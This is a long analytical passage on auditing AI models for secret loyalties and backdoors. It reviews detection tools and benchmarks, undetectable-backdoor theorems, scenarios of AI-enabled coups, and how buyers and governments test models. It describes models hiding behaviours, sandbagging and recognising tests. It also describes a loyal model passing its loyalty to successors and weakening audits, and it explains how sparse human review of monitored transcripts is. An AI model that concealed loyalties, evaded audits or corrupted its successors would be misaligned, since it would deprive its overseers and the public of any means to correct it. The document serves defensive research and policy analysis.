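AuditBench's tools sometimes exposed favouritism towards a group. The auditing agent seldom found a model's special treatment of Anthropic staff by chatting with it. One tool had the model being audited write the user's side of the conversation, and it repeatedly produced users who worked at Anthropic. That led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, both of which had the weaker training against confession.

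The benchmark's scores are only a rough guide to how well audits find loyalties in general. Only four of the 56 models have the pro-Russian loyalty, and Sheshadri and colleagues used two of those while developing their tools. Every model on the benchmark also has a hidden behaviour, so the scores measure how well an agent identifies a behaviour it knows is there. An auditor of a real model would first have to decide whether there was one.

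### Tools that came after

Several newer tools have improved on these scores, but most need something that the auditor of a real model may not have, such as a clean copy of the model or a good guess about what is hidden.

One approach is to make the model report on itself, but asking it directly is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims and trained behaviours to Llama 3.3 70B, the open model used for AuditBench's main results, and to a version with a known hidden objective. Neither gave reliable answers. Concealment isn't the only possible reason, because the altered model may have been unable to describe its own objective, in which case making it more honest would not help.

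In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of models with known behaviours from the same base model, and trained a small add-on that causes each of them to describe its own behaviour. They then attached the add-on to models that had not been used in training. On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool.

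These figures probably predate a correction to the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues found that faulty training data had caused many of their models to write imaginary replies from the user, so they retrained the affected models and reran everything. Their own best tool now scores 58.0%, so it is unclear whether the introspection adapters still perform better.

The adapters learn to report what has changed since the base model, so they work less well when the base model already contains the hidden behaviour. When Shenoy and colleagues started from such a model, the share of answers that reported the behaviour fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. A company that builds on a supplier's model with a loyalty already inside would have the same problem. In a separate test, the adapter got a model to disclose 16 of its 52 trained habits, but never the objective that explained them. An auditor could likewise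 discover several odd favours without identifying who benefits from them.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 83–91%, for an improved method of steering a model's internal activations towards honesty. This covers only the AuditBench models that learned their behaviour from documents. AuditBench's own best tool scores 83–87% on the same kind of model, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.

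Another method works without the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, gave a suspect model a little extra training on blatant examples of a behaviour, while allowing only a small share of its weights to change. A model that already behaves that way in some hidden circumstance should be quicker to learn to do so openly than one that doesn't.

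Researchers tested the extra training on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, and on five honest counterparts. The training distinguished the two groups, but ten kinds of probing prompt, with 100 replies to each from every model, did not. For most behaviours, the training worked best when it could change 3–10% of the weights. It stopped working when it could change so many that every model learned the behaviour easily.

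Kane and colleagues also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were built on, using examples that only roughly matched the hidden behaviour. They chose models that showed their behaviour clearly, and the model with the pro-Russian loyalty was not among them. An auditor using the method to find a loyalty would have to guess the principal and write examples of favouritism towards it, but would not need to know when the model shows that favouritism. The auditor would also need permission to train the model, and another model or behaviour for comparison. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

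*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for bringing out conditional behaviours without the auditor having to guess what they are. The method requires access to the suspect model's internal values and to a clean version of the same model. A developer that keeps copies from each stage of training may have one. But if an insider planted the loyalty early, the later copies also contain it and cannot serve as the clean version.

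### What a developer has tested

In one of Anthropic's published tests of its own audits, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company.

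The word "overtly" is an important limit, because the saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they were doing. The sample is also small. An audit that caught only 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

Anthropic is less confident about planted behaviours. According to NDTV, the company wrote in a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected narrowly targeted bad behaviours, such as backdoors from deliberate data poisoning, to be "especially difficult to catch". Most of the report concerns what the model might do by itself. In one pathway that Anthropic examined, the model poisons the training data of a later model, and a secret loyalty might spread the same way.

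Anthropic's risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on monitoring the training data and on the model's ability to keep secrets. In a revision, Anthropic clarified that its staged attacks on the monitoring system had tested one key component, not the whole system. The tests therefore don't establish how well the full system would work against an insider who knew how its parts fitted together.

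A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. *Section 4b*, an independent summary of part of the card for Mythos Preview, describes a test in which an investigator tries to get a secret out of a model. After 100 turns of questioning, Mythos Preview had kept its secret in about 15% of cases, and the older Opus 4.6 had done so more often. Persistent questioning therefore usually succeeds against these models, but it can only extract a secret that the model can put into words. The self-report experiments with Llama suggest that a model might favour a principal without being able to say so.

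These tests mainly cover models that work against their developer. A model with a secret loyalty might do nothing that looks like sabotage. It could serve Anthropic well for years while treating one outside party, or one of the company's own executives, slightly better than everyone else. An auditor would have to look for favouritism, and these tests give little idea of how often Anthropic's audit would find it.

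### Why the experiments don't test the theorems

None of the hidden behaviours in these audits used a cryptographic key, so a failed audit shows only that its tools and budget were not enough, not that planted loyalties are undetectable in the sense of the theorems.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform deliberately on capability tests, and another team tried to identify them. None of the ten detection methods worked reliably, according to Shenoy and colleagues. Some months later, their introspection adapter got two of those models to report underperforming on purpose in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't do it. If each reply counts as one test, that is a distinguishing advantage of about 17 percentage points. The adapter is far from a reliable detector, but a theorem of undetectability would have ruled out even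 this advantage.

Successful audits don't refute the theorems about undetectable backdoors. Kane and colleagues' light retraining is an efficient procedure, so if lattice problems are hard, it would fail on backdoored Fourier networks. They tested it on ordinary language models, which the Fourier proof doesn't cover. The trial by Choudhary and colleagues on image classifiers is the closest anyone has come to testing detectors on a provably hidden backdoor.

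The experiments are more useful for comparing auditors than for predicting how often a real audit would succeed. They show how much an auditor gains from knowing the principal, having the training data or having a clean copy of the model. The detection rates could be too low for a real case, because the auditing agents were mostly small and cheap and a developer could afford better ones. The rates could also be too high, because an insider with access to the company's own tests could rework a loyalty until it passed all of them. Neither Sheshadri and colleagues nor Lamerton and Roger did this, though Sheshadri and colleagues did train their models to resist requests for a confession.

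## Can a coup prepared through secretly loyal AI be detected in time?

The loyalties in these audits could do little damage, because the models were small and controlled nothing. Researchers who fear an AI-enabled coup are worried about far more capable models, which would do most of an AI company's research and later run military equipment. People might discover a loyalty in such a model only when its principal used it to take power.

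### Three ways AI could help a coup

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and anyone the plotters approach may refuse or reveal the plot. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this dependence on other people once it surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, hacking and strategy. The paper describes three risk factors.

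One route to a coup is open loyalty. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that put the leader's orders above the law, and defend this as the normal chain of command. A second is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons that nobody else can match. The third is secret loyalty in the AI systems that an army or ministry relies on.

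These risk factors reinforce one another. If a company's AI research systems openly obey its chief executive, the executive can order them to build hidden loyalties into later models. Exclusive access to the best research models makes those loyalties harder for outsiders to find. The secretly loyal models could then hide their abilities during tests and give the executive's opponents bad advice.

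Catching every secret loyalty would not rule out an AI-enabled coup, since a leader might seize power with openly obedient robots or superior hacking tools. Secret loyalties add a way into institutions that would never knowingly accept AI loyal to that leader.

### From one model to an army

In the path Forethought describes, someone inside an AI company first plants a secret loyalty in a model that the company uses for its own research. Banerjee expects planters to wait until such a model can do most of the planting, because training a broad loyalty is probably too hard for one person.

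The loyal model then helps to build its successor. A company may train the new model from fresh random weights, in which case the loyalty can pass only through the old model's work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents at the leading companies already write most of the research code, generate and filter training data, score the answers of models in training, and help to write the tests that a new model must pass. The paper warns of a "misalignment cycle", in which a model that is misaligned by accident shapes its successor and then helps to test it, so the successor picks up the flaw and the test misses it. A planted loyalty could spread in the same way.

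Experiments partly support the idea that a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty to its successor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites two studies in which traits passed from one model to another through training data, even after filtering. But the researchers in those studies chose the trait and arranged the transfer. A secretly loyal model would have to act on its own initiative, in a company where people and other models might notice, and its successor would have to end up with the same loyalty rather than a distorted version.

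Small failure rates add up over several generations. Suppose, for illustration, that each transfer of the loyalty to a successor model works 80% of the time and that each generation's audit has a 20% chance of catching it. The chance that the loyalty survives five generations undetected is then (0.8 × 0.8)⁵, or about 11%. If transfers never fail and each audit has only a 2% chance of success, the chance is about 90%. The calculation treats the audits as independent, which favors the defenders. A loyal model that helps with the audits could lower their chance of success each time, and it could check its successor and try again if the transfer failed.

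Next, the loyalty spreads to customers. Forethought says a whole AI workforce could share it even if the systems look different, because they could all be adapted from one loyal model or built by the same loyal AI researchers. Armies would test the systems they bought, but by then the loyal researchers could already have prepared those systems to pass. Forethought therefore thinks the crucial time to prevent a loyalty may be long before any army is involved.

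Finally, the principal gives the order. The plotters might not need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other units from intervening. Forethought describes the full path in a scenario about a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs the only American frontier AI project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him and has them build loyalty to him into every new generation. Outside organisations test the models but find nothing, because their own AI is too far behind. The army deploys drones and tanks that run on these models, and combat robots eventually surround the White House.

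### Where the conditions stand in late 2026

Banerjee says that a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if the planter can train the intended loyalty into the model, the model can conceal it, and the model has both the ability and the opportunity to do great harm.

He thinks models already understand a principal's goals well enough, or soon will. It is less certain that training produces the intended loyalty. A planter who wanted a model to favour North Korea's leader in a few conversations might get one that supported authoritarian governments in general, which people would soon notice. Banerjee is alarmed by two experiments in which planted loyalties did not spill over in this way. Both loyalties were narrow, however, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when and how to help.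 The loyalty condition therefore holds for narrow loyalties but is unproven for a model that could carry out Reeves's plan.

Banerjee is least sure about concealment. Developers can read a model's written reasoning and deny it private channels, so it has less privacy than any human spy. But Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. They also report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as Hacker-Opus. Anthropic's auditors identified three models deliberately trained as saboteurs, but those models had not been trained in concealment.

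For the last condition, Banerjee names three capabilities, any one of which might be enough: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. He considers persuasion speculative and physical control further off, so he worries most about automated research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the broad directions and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. The leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without any human involvement between 2027 and 2028. If they are right, audits may be able to rely on people who have watched a model's entire development for only another year or two.

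### From the theorems to an undetectable coup

The theorems might seem to settle the matter, since a backdoor that no efficient test can find would give no warning of a coup. But that conclusion needs four premises:

1. A planter can put an undetectable backdoor into the kind of model that would matter.
2. The behaviour it hides is enough to seize power.
3. The planter keeps the necessary control until training ends.
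4. Nothing outside the model gives the plan away.

The available proofs only partly support the premise about planting. Against auditors who can read the weights, they cover loyalties triggered by a password in obfuscated language models, which are far from practical. They don't cover broad loyalties that work without a key. Passing a loyalty to successor models is a further difficulty for the planter, because a cryptographic backdoor sits in the weights of one model and the proof covers it only while nobody uses it. To pass the loyalty on, the model has to change data, code or scores, which investigators can examine without solving a lattice problem. A loyal model could in theory give its successor a new undetectable backdoor, but it would need a practical construction that human cryptographers haven't found.

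Whether the hidden behaviour is enough to seize power depends on what people have let the model control. A backdoor in a loan classifier won't bring down a government, but a password that put thousands of autonomous weapons under new command might. Forethought also describes a scenario in which officers all rely on one AI system for strategic advice, and a plotter makes every copy advise them to support the coup at the same moment. In April 2025 it judged that these scenarios needed AI far beyond what then existed. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has since reduced the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption, but disrupting a state is much easier than ruling it. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting.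 As long as these models assist soldiers rather than replace them, a coup still needs people to carry out unlawful orders.

Keeping control of a model until training ends is hard. Banerjee imagines a planter who acts in the ninth month of a year-long training run, so the loyalty has to survive three more months of honest training. A planter who waits until the end avoids that risk, but companies now keep updating models after release, so training has no fixed end. They also replace their models often, so an engineer who gets access once may plant a loyalty in a model that the company retires a few months later. A chief executive, or a state with an insider who stays for years, is much better placed to keep control.

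Evidence outside the model could betray the plan, as other evidence did in earlier back door cases. Leaked files gave the main evidence against the NSA over Dual EC, and a half-second delay exposed the back door in xz. At an AI company, colleagues, computing bills or stored data could expose the planter. The planter could replace the colleagues with AI systems that do the research, but their work leaves a written record that human conspirators would avoid making. People read almost none of that record. According to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI work a week, one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those, or at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

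All four premises could be true at once for a planter with lasting control of a company that had automated its research and supplied autonomous weapons. Most of that planter's advantage would come from their position, and cryptography would add only protection against inspection.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. He gives five reasons, all of which depend on a human having planted the loyalty for a particular principal.

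Banerjee suggests that the method for planting a loyalty may show defenders how to detect one. If they are as capable as the attacker and have as much computing power, they can run the same method themselves and study what distinguishes the resulting models. Banerjee calls this a weak claim because he says only that detection is possible. There is some evidence for it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that extra training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's internal activations, and that an examiner can use these to work out what the subject was.

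This approach fails exactly where a theorem of white-box undetectability applies. The definition already assumes that the auditor knows the planter's method and lacks only the secret key. Suppose the bank ran Snoogle's Backdoor algorithm 10,000 times and honest training 10,000 times, then trained a detector on the 20,000 labelled models. The whole procedure is an efficient test, so the theorem covers it, and the detector would do hardly better than a coin toss on the next model. Training on models made with other keys doesn't reveal the key Snoogle used.

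Banerjee adds that planters will want to check that the loyalty they planted works, and that defenders might copy the check. Defenders can't do this for a cryptographic backdoor, because the check requires a key they don't have. But to check a broad loyalty, the planter has to put the model into situations where it should favour the principal, and defenders who guess the principal can do the same. His argument therefore holds for broad loyalties, which would be the most useful in a coup, though the planter still knows better which situations to try.

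Another of his reasons is that a planter who uses an AI research system has to instruct it in fairly ordinary language, specifically enough to direct the work. Defenders can therefore watch what people type without having to understand everything a superhuman system does. No theorem about models weakens this defence, because it doesn't involve examining the model.

Monitoring a company's logs for instructions to create secretly loyal models would miss a foreign intelligence service that prepared poisoned data on its own computers. Honest researchers also ask for loyal models, as in the work behind *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, and Forethought admits that such requests are hard to tell from a real attempt. If the monitor is an AI model, somebody may have corrupted it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to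 put a backdoor into a classifier that screens for harmful requests. Monitoring also has to catch the instruction early, because once one loyal generation is building the next, nobody has to type it again.

Banerjee also proposes that models from different companies check one another's work. A planter who reaches one company probably hasn't reached the others, so if three models do the same task and one has a hidden loyalty, comparing its work with that of the other two should expose the discrepancy. This check is less promising against accidental misalignment, since every company might fail for the same reason.

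Cross-checking one model with another can work even against a backdoor that no examination would reveal. An auditor who inspects a model in advance doesn't have the trigger, but a second model working alongside it sees the same input and can flag a suspicious response. But the check has to come before the action, and it can't settle matters of judgement on which models without secret loyalties often disagree. It would also have to cover AI research itself, which means giving a rival's model access to a company's most valuable secrets. Banerjee expects that several states will have insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated. He doubts that any one state will have them at every company, but a state with insiders at the two or three largest might not need the rest.

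He also argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once, because a company can dismiss an engineer, prosecutors can charge them, and the company can then retrain the model with more confidence. After an accidental failure, by contrast, the next training run may fail in the same way. This is a good reason to expect fewer repeated attempts, but a coup needs only one successful attempt. He adds that a loyalty points to the principal, which gives defenders a place to look. But the principal may not be the planter or even know about the loyalty, so the company could dismiss the wrong person and leave the planter in place. And if the loyalty has already reached later models, the company must find a version from before the attack and rebuild from there.

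The list of plausible principals is short. Banerjee counts about 25 that deserve high priority, mainly senior officials of powerful states and leaders of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training systems. An auditor can test a model for loyalty to each of them. Detecting a preference of five percentage points takes about 1,600 comparisons if the auditor tests only one name. Testing many names takes more comparisons per name, because the auditor needs stronger evidence for each to avoid false alarms. With the usual correction for multiple tests, 25 principals would take roughly 80,000 comparisons on each model and 2,000 would take about 10 million, both within a large company's budget.

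Those numbers apply only to favours the model does in ordinary work. If the loyalty activates only in a crisis, the auditor has to test every name in every plausible crisis and make each scenario convincing. If it activates only with a cryptographic password, the list of names is useless, because the model treats the principal like anyone else until it receives the password.

### If one company is far ahead

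Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull away from the rest as AI speeds up AI research. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A company with a four-month lead could then be as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a much weaker model from three years earlier.

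If one company's AI were far ahead of the others, checks between companies would lose most of their value, since the weaker models couldn't follow the stronger one's work. Learning the attacker's signature also depends on defenders being about as capable as the attacker. Forethought warns that buying weapons from several manufacturers wouldn't help if all of them used the leading company's AI to design their products.

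Some simple tests, such as swapping suppliers' names in thousands of bids, would still work on a much stronger model because they don't take much intelligence to run. But such a model is more likely to recognise them as tests. Monitoring what people type would also still work, as long as someone outside the planter's control could read the logs.

### When the chief executive controls the audit

Banerjee's five reasons assume that the planter doesn't run the defence. Forethought thinks a secretly loyal AI would most likely serve executives at leading AI projects. These executives can demand unmonitored access to the strongest models by arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risks. Banerjee adds that their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over.

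A chief executive may not need an undetectable backdoor, because the internal audit team reports to the executive. The executive can narrow the team's task, withhold the training data, ignore the findings, or have the team examine one model and then deploy another. Once AI systems carry out the audits, they may share the loyalty they are supposed to look for. This is one reason Forethought distrusts any audit that a lone leading project runs on itself.

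Forethought prefers independent auditors with access to the model's internals, its training data and the history of the code. If a company refuses, Forethought suggests that an internal team should examine everything while outsiders work with less access. This is a sensible compromise if the threat is a rogue engineer, but a chief executive could dismiss the members of the internal team.

An executive who decides how much outside auditors may see can limit them to querying the model. This is the only level of access at which a proof of undetectability applies to something like a present-day language model. The signature construction of 2022 needs no impractical obfuscation, and its proof covers every efficient auditor with black-box access.

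The defenders' other advantages depend on who can act without the executive's permission. Customers can compare the company's models with a rival's, and the executive would be near the top of their list of people a model might secretly serve. But they can test only the models they receive, and the loyal one may be working inside the company on the next generation. Catching the executive once is enough if a board or a government can remove them. In Forethought's story, however, Reeves runs a national project with very broad authority, and he commands the robots by the time anybody objects.

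Employees are the best safeguard for now, since an executive probably still needs several engineers to build in the secret loyalty, and any of them could report it. Forethought also argues that safeguards can help even if a leader has the power to remove them. Some leaders who would never plan a coup might still take an easy opportunity for one. Abolishing an audit takes a deliberate decision, which other people may notice and resist.

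### Reasons to doubt the scenario

One objection is that nobody can yet plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. Forethought conceded in 2025 that this would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was basic and easy to discover. The 2026 experiments weaken the claim that such deception is easy to discover, since black-box audits mostly failed to find a loyalty even in a small model. They do less to counter the point about technical work, because the researchers trained their own models and had no colleagues to deceive.

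Loyalties may also be too fragile to last. Banerjee mentions models that researchers trained only to write insecure code, but which then endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans by AI. If narrow training can have such broad effects, a planter can't be confident of getting the loyalty they wanted, let alone the same one five model generations later. In the experiment on loyalty to a politician, the behaviour nearly vanished in unfamiliar conversations when models were trained on a smaller amount of poisoned data. But a well-placed insider could test and correct the loyalty many times, and the methods companies are developing to make models keep their intended values could also help a planter.

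Another reason for scepticism is that coups are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Generals are also unlikely to hand their weapons to software they can't trust. Forethought answers that a war or a rival's progress could force them to hurry. This seems plausible for some weapons, but a coup would need enough fully autonomous forces to defeat or paralyse the human ones. The longer it takes to deploy those forces, the more generations of models the secret loyalty has to survive and the more chances people have to find it.

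Planters also risk being betrayed by the AI, because if nobody can reliably tell what a model is loyal to, they can't either. Forethought considers the case in which plotters stage a coup with AI that only appears loyal to them, succeed for a while and then lose power to the AI. That risk might deter a cautious person, but someone who wanted absolute power badly enough might accept it, exposing everyone else to it too.

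## What can the buyer of a model learn by testing it?

Banks and ministries that buy a model seldom see how the supplier trained it, so they test the finished product. The result should change their opinion of the supplier only if backdoored models fail the test more often than clean ones.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the bank puts the chance that Snoogle planted a backdoor at 10%, and its test flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 suppliers the bank trusts as much as Snoogle, it would expect 1,000 to have planted backdoors. The test would flag 450 of the 9,000 clean models. If its distinguishing advantage is 0.01, it would also flag 6% of the backdoored models, or 60. Since 60 of the 510 flagged models would be backdoored, a flag would raise the bank's estimate for Snoogle from 10% to about 12%. With an advantage of 0.12, the test would flag 170 backdoored models, and a flag would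 raise the estimate to about 27%.

| Distinguishing advantage | Suspicion after a flag | Suspicion after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 9.9% |
| 0.12 | 27% | 8.8% |
| 0.90 | 68% | 0.6% |

Most models pass, so the last column will usually apply to the bank. At an advantage of 0.12, a pass lowers the bank's suspicion by just over one percentage point.

The figure of 0.12 is the average result from a trial in which Choudhary and colleagues ran three existing detectors on image classifiers. A better detector might beat it. The figure is probably also too high for these three, because Choudhary and colleagues ignored the sign of each difference between the share of backdoored models flagged and the share of clean models flagged. A detector that flagged one in ten backdoored models and three in ten clean ones therefore scored 0.20 instead of −0.20. With the signs restored,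 the 27 results average about 0.05, and a flag would raise the bank's suspicion to only about 18%. The 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption. In the trial, the detectors flagged anything from none to all of the clean models, depending on the network and dataset.

A buyer could run many tests. If each had an advantage of 0.12 and the results were independent, passing 18 tests would lower the buyer's estimated probability of a backdoor from 10% to 1%, although a clean model would have only a 40% chance of passing all 18. In practice, detectors often search for similar traces, so a backdoor that escapes one is likely to escape others. Extra tests don't help against a provably undetectable backdoor, because the proof also covers any efficient combination of tests.

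### The missing clean reference

To do these sums, the bank has to know how often its test flags clean models, so it needs models it knows are clean. In Goldwasser and colleagues' game, the referee can make as many as necessary by running the honest training algorithm. For a small loan classifier, the bank might do something similar by paying a second firm to train another on the same data. Nobody outside a frontier developer has the data, code and computing power to do this for a frontier model, and the developer may complete only one full training run.

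Without a clean reference, "undetectable" has no definite meaning for a frontier model. Someone has to specify the honest procedure first, and only the party under suspicion can do that. A dishonest developer could include the step that plants the backdoor in its description of its normal procedure. Its models would then match the reference, and the definition would be useless to the buyer.

The theorems' negative results apply better to real buyers. For the models that the proofs cover, which are mostly not frontier models, a buyer who knows less than the auditor in the formal game would be no better than that auditor at detecting a backdoor.

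Backdoor detectors are hard for an auditor to calibrate. The auditor can run a detector on open models from other companies and count the false alarms. But if it then flags the suspect model, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or was just trained on an unusual mixture of data.

One way around this is to test whether the model does something the buyer objects to, rather than whether it resembles an honest model. If swapping suppliers' names shows that the lending agent favours Snoogle, the bank can reject the agent without knowing whether anyone planted the favouritism. This kind of test doesn't need a clean model for comparison, but the auditor still has to think of the right harm to look for.

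### Downloading, querying and fine-tuning

A buyer who downloads the weights at least knows that the model they audit is the one they will use, and the supplier can't alter it afterwards or see what they do with it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models this way. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version, with the weights stored less precisely, because the developer, Z.ai, appeared to serve that version to its own users. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published test scores to rule out errors in its set-up, but a backdoored model would normally pass that check too.

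A buyer who queries a service has only black-box access, and the audit is out of date as soon as the provider changes the model, whether openly as an upgrade or quietly. Repeating a fixed set of questions every week would probably reveal a large change, but the answers would stay the same if the provider replaced a clean model with one that differs only on a trigger. A dishonest provider could also recognise an auditor's account and give it a different model from everyone else. CAISI warns that tests run through Z.ai's own service might give different results from its tests of the downloaded weights, especially on security.

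With honest American developers, too, the tested model can differ from the one customers get. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full abilities. It tested security with the public safeguards on. The capability scores therefore describe versions that ordinary customers can't buy.

A buyer who gets a model through a well-known cloud provider may wrongly assume that the provider has tested it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article on US policy towards Chinese models, reports that Microsoft is the only major cloud provider to have publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, and leaves that to the customer.

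The third kind of buyer fine-tunes somebody else's base model, training it further on their own data. They control this last stage and can compare the model before and after, which helps them catch tampering by their own staff. The comparison doesn't help them detect a supplier's backdoor, which would be present in both versions. Rising accuracy during fine-tuning can also mislead them. In trials by Choudhary and colleagues, planting backdoors reduced accuracy, and fine-tuning quickly restored it while many of the backdoors kept working.

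The fine-tuner's customers know even less. According to Just Security, the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. A firm that buys code-writing software may not know whose base model it is relying on.

### What CAISI has found in Chinese models

CAISI is part of NIST, the institute that once made Dual EC a standard. Its page on NIST's website, which now bears its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks the assessment of adversaries' AI, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for the same thing, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

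Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models released since January 2025. The first large comparison, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

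Later reports covered other developers and newer models. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, highly censored in Chinese. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2 did better on security. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, though it never refused to help develop software exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint exercise by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, looked only at the hacking skills of Moonshot's next model.

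None of these findings concerns a hidden backdoor, and the benchmarks described in the GLM-5.2 assessment include no test for one. A model that is easy to hijack is dangerous, but any outsider can exploit that weakness, and it can arise without anyone planting it. Repeating Party narratives is an open bias, which CAISI could measure by asking the model questions. A buyer can use these results to decide whether a model is safe to connect to an email account, but can learn little from them about whether its maker built in a backdoor.

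The security company CrowdStrike, cited by Just Security, found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This looks like a trigger, and testers found it without a key. It might equally be a side effect of training the model to be careful about politics. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but a buyer who needs secure code has reason to avoid the model either way.

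The Kimi K3 assessment also shows how a model can be tested before buyers can get the copy they will run. The two institutes published it on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before the date by which the company planned to release the weights. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 afterwards had to trust that the file contained the model the institutes had tested.

### Standards, purchasing and jurisdiction

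A writer in Just Security who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department wants the government to turn such tests into standards. He lists backdoors among the things that are "all measurable", and says that a model that passes the standards would be considered safe. This is too optimistic about backdoors. Testers can measure how often they find backdoors, but if a planter used a provably undetectable construction, no standard based on efficient tests could certify that the model was clean.

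NIST can't make its guidelines binding itself, but they can become contract terms. Its rules on protecting sensitive unclassified information began as guidance and became a condition of defence contracts, and the author expects testing standards to follow the same path. According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation at the purchasing stage. If a contract only required the supplier to pass a backdoor test with an advantage of 0.12, a pass would lower the agency's suspicion from 10% to 8.8%. The agency would learn more from evidence that only the supplier has, such as the auditable records *AI Integrity* recommends of what data went into a model and where it came from.

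Governments can also ban a product on grounds that don't require testing it. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the antivirus software of the Russian company Kaspersky. It reasoned that Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to its users' machines. A January 2025 rule on connected vehicles restricted a whole class of Chinese and Russian technology on similar grounds. Just Security presents both as models for restricting Chinese AI.

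This approach fits the theorems better than a certificate does, since it relies on who could have planted something and what they could gain. But it excludes honest Chinese developers along with dishonest ones, and it would miss an American engineer working for a foreign service.

A government may distrust an American vendor too. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is not evidence of a backdoor, although the phrase suggests tampering. The dispute was about the limits Anthropic set on military use of its models. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites an Axios report from April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos despite the blacklisting. An army may find a vendor's open refusal of certain work inconvenient, but it can see the refusal and buy elsewhere, which it couldn't do with a secret loyalty.

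Foreign governments could apply the Kaspersky reasoning to American models. They could point to Dual EC, a standard that an American intelligence agency promoted and could probably break. They often have less access to the models than CAISI has, because the strongest American models are available only as services. CAISI is not a neutral judge for them either, since NIST lists among its tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The British institute is better placed to reassure them. According to Just Security, the institute's published evaluations covered only American systems until 2026, but they were not a search for American backdoors in particular.

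### Treating the model as a member of staff

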